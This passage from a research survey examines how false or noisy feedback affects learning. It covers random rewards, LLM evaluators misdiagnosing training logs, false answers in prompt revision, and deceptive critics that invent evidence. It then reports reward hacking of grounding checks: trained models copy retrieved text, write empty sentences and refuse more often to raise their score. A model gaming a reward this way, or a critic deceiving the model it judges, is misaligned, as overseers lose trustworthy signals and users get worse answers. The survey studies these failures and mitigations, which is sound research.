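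If an evaluator assigns rewards at random, $J$ is zero and the formula predicts no improvement. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a newer test, AIME 2025.

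The survey describes three competing explanations for the gains. The first is clipping, the rule that limits how far a single update can go. Clipping may favour answers the model already tends to give, and for Qwen these include code-style reasoning, which often works. Rad and colleagues' theory leaves clipping out because its effect disappears when the steps are very small. The second explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. The third is that the gains depend on the strength of the model and clipping is too weak to explain them, since some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

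The same dependence appears when the rewards come from the model itself. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that rewards based on a model's confidence, or on the majority vote among its answers, strengthen whatever the model already tends to produce. Training makes the majority answer to a question more common when it is right, and can do the same when it is wrong. In their longer runs, scores rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

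An improvement after training on diagnoses is therefore weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs without the diagnoses, and it should use more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

### Updates made of text

None of these results covers a diagnosis that a model uses to rewrite a prompt or a reward function. The formula requires a score for each attempt and an update that averages over many attempts. A sentence has no slope, and Melcer and colleagues' point that textual feedback has no step size also applies when the feedback is false.

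An error rate for diagnoses cannot predict the result of acting on them, because the same error in the text can have different results. A model that acts on diagnosis D from the running example, "the last edit did harm", will probably undo the edit. If the edit had helped, the learner gets worse, and if it had no effect, little changes. If the edit was harmful, the diagnosis leads to the right decision for a bad reason. A correct diagnosis can also lead to a bad rewrite.

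Testing each rewrite before adopting it limits the damage. Suppose the old prompt solves 70% of problems and a false diagnosis leads to one that solves 65%. If the system tests each prompt on a separate random set of 100 problems, the worse prompt will score higher about one time in five.

Distillation falls between learning from scores and learning from text. The teacher's probabilities set the direction and size of the update for every word, but they depend on how the teacher responds to the diagnosis, which TPR and FPR do not measure. Stored notes break the independence assumption in another way, because one false note can affect every later task that uses it. Measuring these effects requires experiments that give learners false text.

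The formula would also need further work to cover ordinary rewards that include partial scores or penalties for single steps, and its two error rates can change as the learner changes.

### What to do with a rejected diagnosis

If a checker rejects a diagnosis, the system still has an attempt to score. Suppose a group has two good attempts and two bad ones, with correct scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the checker rejects the diagnosis of one good attempt. The table shows each attempt's advantage, not divided by the standard deviation.

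| Policy | Other good attempt | Good attempt with rejected diagnosis | Each bad attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give zero reward | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Give the average of the other rewards | +0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Ask again, and accept a correct second diagnosis | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Discard the attempt | +0.67 | None | −0.33 |
| Use the success recorded in the log | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

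Giving an answer zero reward when its evaluation fails punishes the learner for the evaluator's mistake. In Bhattarai and colleagues' system, published in May 2026, the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, has to return a score for each criterion in a fixed format, and an answer gets zero if the program cannot read the result. This prevents the learner from gaining by breaking the judge's output. But if long answers break it more often, the learner has a reason to write short ones, whatever their quality. The rule also detects only formatting errors, so a correctly formatted score based on a misreading still counts in full.

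The share of zero rewards fell during Bhattarai and colleagues' training run. The answers may have become better, easier for the judge to process, or both. The researchers ran the training once and had not compared the judge with people or other judges.

Giving the attempt the group's average reward is gentler, since it neither rewards nor punishes the attempt. But a bad attempt would normally have a negative advantage, so a learner that is likely to fail can gain by making its log hard to diagnose. If the system divides by the standard deviation, the extra average value also lowers that deviation and enlarges the other advantages, by about 15% in this group.

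Asking again recovers some good attempts but requires another call to the evaluator. It also gives false diagnoses more chances to pass. If the checker passes 9% of false diagnoses, the chance that at least one passes in three independent tries is about 25%.

A second opinion can instead be used to estimate the error rate. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose the first checker accepts 60 answers and rejects 100, and the second model overturns 3 of 10 sampled rejections. At that rate, about 30 of the 100 rejections would be wrong, so the first checker would have missed about 30 of 90 good answers, or a third. The estimate assumes that the second model is right and that the first checker's 60 acceptances were all correct.

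Discarding looks neutral, but it can change the mix of attempts. Take 50 good and 50 bad attempts, and suppose that 50% of the good attempts' diagnoses pass the check and 90% of the bad ones' do. This could happen if successful attempts last longer and their diagnoses contain more claims that can fail. The system keeps 25 good attempts and 45 bad ones, so the good share falls from 50% to

$$\frac{25}{25+45} \approx 36\%$$

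With correct scores, GRPO would still favour the good attempts. If we treat the batch as one group, each remaining good attempt has an advantage of 0.64 instead of 0.50, but there are half as many, so their total advantage falls from 25 to about 16. The effect is worse if the system imitates the remaining attempts, because most of them are failures. An evaluator that summarised them would also report a success rate of 36% for a learner that succeeds half the time.

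Retrying each rejected diagnosis once, with the same chances of passing, would raise the share of good attempts to 43%. Weighting each remaining attempt by one over its pass rate, 2 for good attempts and 1.11 for bad ones, would restore the share to 50%. The system can estimate those pass rates if the log records which attempts succeeded.

Another option is to keep doubtful attempts but give them less weight. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model learned from the majority vote among its own answers. A checker with only 25 to 39% precision helped when it changed the weight of each vote, but did harm when it removed answers.

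If the log records success reliably, scoring attempts from that record avoids the evaluator's errors. The system should score every attempt in the group this way, because otherwise one could rank higher just by having a different kind of score. But success may be too rare to learn from, which is often why designers wanted diagnoses.

A fallback that only follows a rejection also misses any false diagnosis that passes the check. Using the trusted measure at regular intervals avoids this. Egashira and colleagues tried it by switching between their faulty checker and a correct one. In the runs that had levelled off, using the correct checker on one step in ten was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. The runs that had collapsed needed it on half the steps, and in most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct answers.

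## Experiments that feed learners false or faulty feedback

False feedback doesn't always make a learner worse. Melcer and colleagues had a model revise its own prompt using feedback that contained either true or false answers. The false answers caused no significant loss of accuracy.

The experiments used three sets of questions. GPQA Diamond has expert-level multiple-choice science questions. Web of Lies has logic puzzles in which the solver must decide whether each of three people tells the truth, and "unknown" is sometimes the right answer. Multistep Arithmetic has calculations that use invented operations. In each run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, started with a one-line prompt and revised it ten times, each time after three training questions.

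To make the feedback false, Melcer and colleagues replaced the right answer with the next option in the list on GPQA, a random answer on Web of Lies, and the right answer plus a random whole number between −10 and 10 on Multistep Arithmetic. In other runs, they left the answer out of the feedback.

The table covers 30 runs per setting of the naive loops, which adopt every revision without testing it. Each p-value is the probability that accuracy would fall at least as much as it did if the change to the feedback made no difference. Because there were four comparisons per dataset, a p-value had to be below 0.0125 to count as significant.

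| Feedback | How the model revises | GPQA Diamond | Web of Lies | Multistep Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | In three steps | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| False answers | In one step | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| No answers | In three steps | 0.95 | 0.00006 | 0.056 |
| No answers | In one step | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

Leaving the answers out significantly hurt performance on Web of Lies, but giving false ones did not. Melcer and colleagues think this is probably because the model seldom learns anything from a particular question. It mostly learns the format of the task and general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid concluding "unknown", or keep the answer within the length limit. A false answer can still show what kind of answer the task expects, which may be why it did less harm than no answer.

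Two other results fit this explanation. Claude improved its prompt for GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic when it was told only to make the prompt better and saw no training questions. When Melcer and colleagues extended training to 100 revisions, giving the same false answer to a question each time, the model did not learn the false answers, though ordinary training on wrong labels would have taught it many of them.

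The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. If false answers had lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations, each naive comparison would have detected the loss 79% of the time, but for a loss of 0.5 standard deviations, the detection rate falls to a little over a third. The validated loops, which test several candidate prompts before adopting one, had only five runs per setting. They would have detected even a loss of 0.8 standard deviations only 12% of the time, so their results are almost no evidence that false answers are harmless there.

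False answers may do more damage when they are used to choose the final prompt. In another test, both groups of runs had false training answers, but one group also had false validation answers. That group did worse on Multistep Arithmetic, with a p-value of 0.0238 against a threshold of 0.025. Melcer and colleagues ran six such comparisons across the three datasets. If false validation answers had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value this low. The result is still plausible, because when almost every validation answer is false, a good prompt scores close to zero, and choosing the highest score is nearly the same as choosing at random.

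### A false claim that improved a prompt

Melcer and colleagues also tested feedback from a critic model, which judged each answer without seeing the right one. A separate loop used the right answers to improve the critic's prompt. Replacing those right answers with false ones again did not significantly reduce performance.

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from this set-up, and the researchers traced its most important section to a mistake by the critic. The model had answered "unknown" throughout a batch of puzzles. The critic gave one of these answers a score of 0, claiming that all three people in the puzzle told the truth, when the puzzle did not give enough information to determine whether one of them did. The next step turned this claim into a general rule that these puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

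The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because most of the model's "unknown" answers were wrong. Suppose the model answers "unknown" on 30 of 100 puzzles and is right on 5. Banning that answer would lose those 5 correct answers and gain at most 25. If 20 of the 30 were right, the ban would lose 20 and gain at most 10. The effect depends on how often "unknown" is correct, so the rule could lower accuracy on a different mix of puzzles.

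Feedback with the true answers usually led to more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". But the model often followed this advice only partly, gave up early and scored lower than when it obeyed false advice.

In this set-up, testing revisions helped mainly by giving the loop more chances to find a good prompt. Melcer and colleagues ran 40 more naive loops and 15 validated loops for each number of candidates from one to five. Testing a single candidate, and keeping the old prompt unless the new one scored higher, brought no significant gain (p = 0.44), either because harmful revisions were uncommon or because 50 validation questions were too few to identify them reliably. Testing five candidates brought a significant gain (p = 0.0014).

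### Criticism of answers that were already right

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the result obtained with false answers. It used true labels but generated feedback from questions that the model had already answered correctly. In its opening example, a prompt had an accuracy of 74.1%. A revision based on a wrong answer raised it to 88.9%, and one based on a right answer lowered it to 38.5%.

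That example is much more extreme than the averages. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, on school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA), and counting objects in a list.

| Feedback comes from | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Object Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, original prompt | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Right answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
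| Right and wrong answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Wrong answers only, no test for lost ability | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Wrong answers only, with that test (STEVE) | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Xu and colleagues write that feedback from right answers consistently made the prompt worse, but the GSM8K score rose slightly and the other two scores fell by less than two points, or about two questions on each test set of 100. Overall, this feedback mostly failed to help. The scores for feedback from right and wrong answers together are identical to those for TextGrad, the ordinary feedback loop on which STEVE builds, so the conditions being compared may differ in more than the choice of answers.

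Their evaluator's instructions gave it little opportunity to approve a right answer, since they asked for "feedback and criticism" and told it to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent". Jin and Chen found the same kind of pressure in code review, where asking models for explanations and corrections made them reject more correct programs.

The two designs overlap more than the results suggest. When Melcer and colleagues attached a false answer to a question that Claude had got right, the feedback also criticised a right answer. But their training sets included real mistakes too, and for these the feedback gave the wrong correction while still correctly marking the model's answer as wrong. Feedback drawn only from right answers never identifies a real mistake. The studies also differ in that Xu and colleagues averaged three runs and used a much weaker model to answer the questions.

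With newer models, mixed feedback still brought large gains. When GPT-5.4 revised prompts for GPT-5.4-mini, TextGrad raised accuracy on a harder object-counting test from 18% to 44%, and STEVE raised it to 52%. This comparison did not include runs that used only right answers.

Feedback based entirely on real mistakes caused a different problem in another of their examples. Repeated revisions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but by the twelfth step the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. Each correction added rules for difficult questions that hurt performance on easy ones.

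STEVE's remedy is a test that weighs gains against losses. It tries each revised prompt on four questions that the current prompt fails and 20 from a set that the original prompt answered correctly. At step $t$, it can accept a revision only if

$$I - (1.5 + 0.1t)\,R > 0$$

where $I$ is the rise in accuracy on the four and $R$ is the fall on the 20. At the start, fixing one of the four counts for 0.25. Losing three of the 20 costs $1.5 \times 0.15 = 0.225$, so the revision can pass, but losing four costs 0.30 and it fails. At the twelfth step, when $t = 11$, losing two is enough to reject it.

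The test does not check whether the criticism was true, and it protects only against problems that show up on 24 questions. It also takes a fairly large number of model calls. One run on Object Counting called the answering model 2,298 times and the evaluator 60 times.

### Correct measurements with the wrong warnings

Wang and colleagues studied feedback in which a program computes the numbers by rule, so the evaluator can't misquote them. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function, and a policy trains on it for a 500-episode probe. The program then computes the success rate and mean shaped reward and compares them with fixed thresholds. High reward with low success produces the warning described earlier, and values below 0.1 for both suggest that the shaped rewards are too weak. Haiku receives the code, numbers and warnings and writes a new function, up to three times, before a final training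 run of 3,000 episodes.

DoorKey-8×8 is a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The final success rate there was 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaped rewards. In one run, Haiku's first reward function gave a small bonus on every step while the agent held the key. Haiku removed that bonus and rewarded progress across the room instead, and success in the probes rose from 29% to 67%.

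Wang and colleagues removed one part of the feedback at a time to find out which part mattered. The table shows average success over about ten runs per setting on DoorKey-8×8 and on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to search a corridor.

| What Haiku sees when it revises the function | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No revision, first function only | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
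| Measurements and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, the list and warnings about this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

All three kinds of revision had correct measurements, so accuracy alone does not explain the differences. With measurements alone, success on KeyCorridor was lower than with the first function. The fixed list recovered much of that loss (p = 0.0017), although it contained no information about the particular run. With the warnings, which are the closest of these inputs to a diagnosis, success was another 10 and 16 points higher, but both gains could be due to chance.

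Part of the original improvement came from better instructions. The first request to Haiku had a short description of the task's interface and no list of faults. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three models (Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) the full description and the list from the start, and compared each model's first function with its revised one on both tasks. The six changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

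The same study also compared the diagnoses with a simple search, allowing each method at most four calls to Haiku and 4,500 episodes. In the search, Haiku wrote two functions, then revised the better one twice using the measurements without any warnings. The search scored 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnoses. Neither difference was significant.

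Some of the warnings may have done harm. On KeyCorridor, switching off the rule for high reward and low success raised final success from 71% to 100%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false alarms. But each figure is an average of only three runs. When they switched off a different rule, which can't produce a warning in a probe this short, success fell from 71% to 18%. Repeating effectively the same procedure can therefore change the result by 53 points.

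The false alarms are clearer in simulated walking and running. Tasks such as HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner, and Hopper, a single hopping leg, reward forward movement on every step and have no success condition, so the software always recorded success as false. Mean reward was around 2,000, so the rule that flags high reward with low success produced a warning in every round, and Haiku kept removing working parts of the reward function.

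The two numbers in each warning matched the log, so a citation check would have passed them. The program's error was to treat a success rate of zero as a measurement of failure. If the log had recorded success as "not applicable", the program would have had no value to compare with the threshold.

The effect of these false alarms on the final policies is less clear. On Hopper, the method with false alarms reached an average return (total reward per episode) of 525. Ordinary training reached 882 with the same total of 1,600 episodes, but the method used 600 of its episodes on probes and then started again. Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule with one that checks for falling or flat returns. The false alarms stopped, but the average return on Hopper fell to 472. On HalfCheetah it rose from 2,040 to 2,215, a small change compared with the variation between runs.

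### Critics that cite evidence

A critique can also mislead a model within a single conversation. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, read a critique of its answer, and decide whether to change it. They instructed the model to assess the critique and revise only when warranted. Some critics objected to every answer. Others objected only to right answers, to mislead the model.

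On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that are easy for strong models, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% when the critic's feedback stated only that the answer looked wrong. It fell to 54.6% when the feedback cited made-up studies and statistics. The accuracy of o4-mini, which is trained to reason at length, fell less, from about 98% to 93% with the first kind of feedback and 95% with the second. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may resist such feedback better.

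When the critic invented evidence against only GPT-4o's right answers, accuracy fell 43.9 points to 52.6%. When it challenged every answer, accuracy was 2.0 points higher because GPT-4o also corrected some of its mistakes, though it had few to correct on such an easy test.

On harder questions, the same behaviour can help. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, answered 32.6% of GPQA Diamond correctly. A persuasive critic that attacked every answer raised its accuracy to 36.7%, while one that attacked only right answers lowered it to 19.9%. The verdicts of the critic that attacked every answer would have a slope of zero in the previous section's noise formula, but they were right about two thirds of the time. Accuracy rose because the model had so many wrong answers to reconsider.

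The strongest critics attached real passages from the web to their critiques. To build WAFER-QA, a test that uses such critics, Ming and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search for evidence for an answer other than the official one. They kept a question only if three separate searches each found plausible evidence, which left 1,282 questions. After one such critique, most of the stronger models lost more than half of their accuracy, with o4-mini as the main exception.

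That loss reflects more than gullibility, because the selection favours questions on which sources disagree, and some may have more than one defensible answer. Ming and colleagues therefore also told the models that they could give several answers. After feedback from critics that objected to every answer, the models gave more than one answer or mentioned the ambiguity in only 14 to 27% of cases.

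WAFER-QA is a reason to be cautious about citations, because a checker would confirm that the quoted passages exist, just as it would pass the two values in diagnosis C. But the experiment does not show how much the citations added, because the critics with web evidence and the critics with invented evidence worked on different questions.

Qwen2.5-32B kept 68.0% accuracy on ARC-Challenge when it wrote its own misleading critiques, but only 60.4% when the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote them. An evaluator much more capable than the learner may therefore do more damage when it is wrong. GPT-4o and Qwen also tended to alternate between right and wrong answers over four rounds of criticism, so their accuracy depended partly on when the conversation stopped.

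Human learners sometimes do well with false feedback. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues assigned 252 people to mathematics lessons with no feedback or with model-written feedback, of which none, half or all contained errors. The groups whose feedback was always right or always wrong both learned significantly more than the group without feedback. The group with half its feedback wrong showed no significant gain. People who got only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the tasks, and Steinbach and colleagues suggest that noticing the errors made them think harder. A reward or a distillation target changes a model's weights without any such check for errors.

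### Training weights on critiques

When a critique is used to update a language model's weights, the effect of a mistake in it depends on how the update uses the critique. In Critique-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues from the first section, a false verdict becomes a false reward. A false explanation affects the update only if it shapes a revision that is added to the group of responses used for training.

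Distillation gives a critique more influence, because the critique can shift the teacher's target for every word. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, note that a noisy critique can therefore be counterproductive. Earlier methods rely on the teacher's existing ability to interpret critiques, while their method also trains that ability.

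Their method alternates between two steps. The first step trains the teacher, which is again the student's own model with the critique added, to tell successful attempts from failed ones, using

$$\tilde{r} = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x, C)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q$ is the probability the teacher assigns to attempt $y$ at task $x$ given critique $C$, $\pi$ is the student's probability for the same attempt, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises $\tilde{r}$ for attempts that succeeded and lowers it for those that failed. The second step moves the student towards the improved teacher.

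Suppose the student gives a failed attempt a probability of 0.01, and a critique that wrongly praises it leads the teacher to give it 0.02. Then $\tilde{r}$ is $\beta \log 2$, which is positive. The outcome shows that the attempt failed, so the first step lowers the probability the teacher gives it, and the teacher learns to give such praise less weight.

This correction needs a reliable record of which attempts succeeded, and it rewards critiques for being informative, whether or not they are true. If an evaluator misquoted a value in the same way every time an attempt failed, the teacher could learn to treat the misquotation as a sign of failure. The method would then benefit from a claim that a grounding check would reject.

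Li and colleagues took critiques from program checks, from comparisons with other attempts at the same task, and from the model itself. Their method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier forms of self-distillation on scientific reasoning and programming. Reinforcement learning from final outcomes alone still worked best on difficult mathematics and when training started from a base model. These comparisons are between whole training methods, so they do not isolate the effect of a false critique.

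### Which part of the feedback was wrong

These experiments made different parts of the feedback false, and none of them altered the recorded values of a run.

| Experiment | What was wrong | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Melcer and colleagues, false answers | The reference answers, including shifted numbers in Multistep Arithmetic | A prompt |
| Xu and colleagues, right answers only | The demand for criticism, since the labels were true | A prompt |
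| Wang and colleagues, walking and running | The conclusion drawn from correctly computed numbers | A reward function |
| Ming and colleagues | The critic's claim, with no evidence, invented evidence or real passages | An answer within a conversation |
| Steinbach and colleagues | The tutor's explanations | What people learned |

The shifted numbers in Multistep Arithmetic are the closest match to a misquoted measurement, but they are reference answers, which show what the learner should have produced, rather than a log of what happened. A false success rate could lead a model to repair a reward function that worked or keep one that failed. A false answer to one arithmetic question has no such direct effect on the prompt.

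None of these experiments compared grounded with ungrounded diagnoses of the same log using equal resources. Melcer and colleagues kept the number of questions and revisions the same, but varied the labels. Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of model calls and episodes, but both had correct numbers.

A direct test could reuse Wang and colleagues' set-up. An evaluator would diagnose each probe, and a program would copy the diagnosis with one value changed, such as a success rate of 0.40 instead of 0.04. The same model would revise the reward function from each version, with the same number of calls and training episodes. In a third condition, the model could receive a diagnosis of another run, to test whether it uses the details at all.

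Such a test would need many runs. In the stricter comparison on KeyCorridor, Haiku's success rate had a standard deviation of about 40 points between runs, so ten runs per group would reliably detect only a difference of about 50 points. Detecting a difference of 15 points 80% of the time would take about 110 runs per group. Starting each pair of runs from the same reward function and random seed could reduce that number.

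## Training runs that use a grounding check as the reward

An evaluator that misstates its log can be trained to stop, and the obvious approach is to reward it for passing a grounding check. Rewarding only the final result may not help. In the VeriGraph experiments described earlier, doing so lowered the share of traceable claims. Several research groups have therefore included the check in the reward. Their models answer questions from documents or write peer reviews, and none of them diagnoses a numerical log, so applying the results to an evaluator is partly inference.

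### How copying raises the reward

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages. A 7-billion-parameter checker estimated the probability that the passages support each sentence. The reward was the share of sentences with a probability of at least 0.5.

A sentence copied from the passages nearly always passes such a check. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and authored otherwise. When Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. People who labelled a different set of answers found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap isn't an artifact of the checker.

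If $s_a$ and $s_c$ are the shares of authored and copied sentences that pass, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the ASQA figures, $R = 0.847 + 0.111\rho$. Answers written entirely in the model's own words would average 0.847, and answers copied entirely would average 0.958, so a model can raise its reward by copying more without getting better at supporting what it writes. The same bias affects systems that use the reward only to choose among answers. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to a question from an untrained model and kept the one with the highest reward, the share of copied text rose for every model and every set of questions.

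The table shows how training changed Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it based on the question alone, such as "The song was released." in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the text.

| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with a KL penalty | GRPO with KL and copy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
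| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Copied words | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% | 11.8% |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |

With plain GRPO, the reward rose to 98.9, close to its maximum, while the answers got worse. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying explains only part of the rise, because copied sentences averaged 95.8 before training. The model must also have picked safer sentences, which is easy in an answer of 14 words.

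Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. It copied very little and converged on sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." These sentences received a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5.

### Penalties that moved the problem

The KL penalty for moving away from the starting model kept copying at its original level. But refusals more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and emptier. In theory, the best policy under this penalty gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

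$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. At the strength used here, 0.04, an advantage of 0.12 in reward makes an answer about 20 times as likely, relative to its competitor, as it was before training. At a strength of 0.4 the factor is only 1.35, but that applies equally to an answer that earned its reward honestly. The penalty cannot tell the two apart.

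The copy penalty subtracted a small amount from the reward for copied text, set so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. The model then declined to answer most questions, and two thirds of the supported sentences it wrote itself were empty.

Pham and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better-supported one. Copying rose from 38.8% to 53.4%. When they chose pairs whose two answers had copied almost equally, it still rose to 44.9%.

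GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every word of an answer the same advantage. For example, an answer with three supported sentences, one of them copied, scores 1, while an answer with two well-grounded sentences of the model's own and one unsupported sentence scores 2/3. Training therefore reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two well-grounded ones. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's score to 1, so the model has a direct incentive to write less. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, 75.5% of the grounded ones and 58.8% of the empty ones, but only 20.7% of the unsupported ones.

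### Credit for single sentences

The remedy in *Copying Is Not Grounding* is a method called Authored-Sentence Credit, which scores each sentence separately. For a sentence $y_s$, a question $q$ and passages $P$, the credit is

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(y_s) < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s, q) < 0.5]\;\cdot\;\phi\big(g(y_s, P)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the share of copied words, and $g$ is the checker's probability that the second text supports the first. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a copied or empty sentence earns nothing. The last factor depends on how confident the checker is:

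$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

A probability of 0.5 earns 0, 0.75 earns 0.58 and 0.99 earns 0.99. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group's answers:

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four of ten sentences earn a credit of 1 and the rest earn 0, the four get an advantage of about +1.22 and the others about −0.82. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group, even if it sits in an otherwise excellent answer.

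Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged the authored sentences. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. The next table gives averages over the five sets and compares the method with a simpler one that also scores sentences separately but doesn't test for copying or emptiness.

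| Model | Errors: untrained | Errors: simple sentence reward | Errors: authored credit | Supported sentences per answer, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.2, 2.2, 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 1.1, 1.0, 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 14.7% | 16.1% | 0.9, 0.9, 1.6 |

The simple reward had the lower error rate on three of the four models, but it also increased copying in all 20 combinations. The full method therefore mainly adds more grounded writing at a similar error rate. Even with the extra sentences, the number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 combinations.

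The measured improvement depends on the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, people found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a fall of a quarter. Gemma's verdicts on the authored sentences in that setting imply a fall of 38%. Two model judges rated the trained model's whole answers about as good as the untrained model's, and exact match on ASQA stayed within a point. Each baseline was a single training run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

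The method rewards supported sentences and gives nothing for declining, so the trained models refused less often, even on questions that the passages didn't answer. On those questions, the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal. An evaluator trained this way could learn never to write that the log doesn't show the cause of a failure, though that is often the most useful thing it could report.

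### Reciting the log

An evaluator trained with a grounding reward can earn it by restating the log, which is even easier than copying passages. This is an inference from the document experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on training logs. Here are four texts about the running example, scored by the share of their claims that a checker passes. Diagnoses C and E each make two statements about the log and draw one conclusion.

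| Text | If the checker ignores conclusions | If unproven conclusions count as ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| "Shaped reward was 0.42, then 0.81. Success was 0.06, then 0.04." | 1 | 1 |
| "The run had 500 episodes." | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis C: "… so the task is learned" | 1 | 0.67 |
| Diagnosis E: "… reward is being collected without finishing the task" | 1 | 0.67 |

Under the first rule, all four texts get the same score, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Under the second, the two texts with no diagnosis get an advantage of +0.17, while the true and false diagnoses both get −0.17. Neither rule trains the evaluator to draw the right conclusion.

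The copy test doesn't carry over unchanged, because an accurate claim about a log has to repeat the logged value. The test for empty sentences carries over better. A program could check each claim against the log of a different run, or against the task description, and give no credit to a claim that also passes there. "The run had 500 episodes" would then earn nothing if every run has 500, but the recital of four values would still earn credit. Rewarding only derived values would fix that, although an evaluator could then earn credit by subtracting one logged value from another without explaining anything.

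### When the checker gives every answer the same score

Copying and recital exploit a check that can tell good text from bad. A check can also fail to separate the answers at all. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four checkers as part of the reward for a medical question-answering agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent searches a medical library and then answers. A checker splits the answer into claims and marks each one supported, neutral or contradicted. The reward is

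$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ measures the match with a reference answer, $K$ is the number of claims, $p_k$ is the checker's confidence, and $s_k$ is 1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. $P$ is a penalty for very short or badly formatted answers. Full support doubles the base reward.

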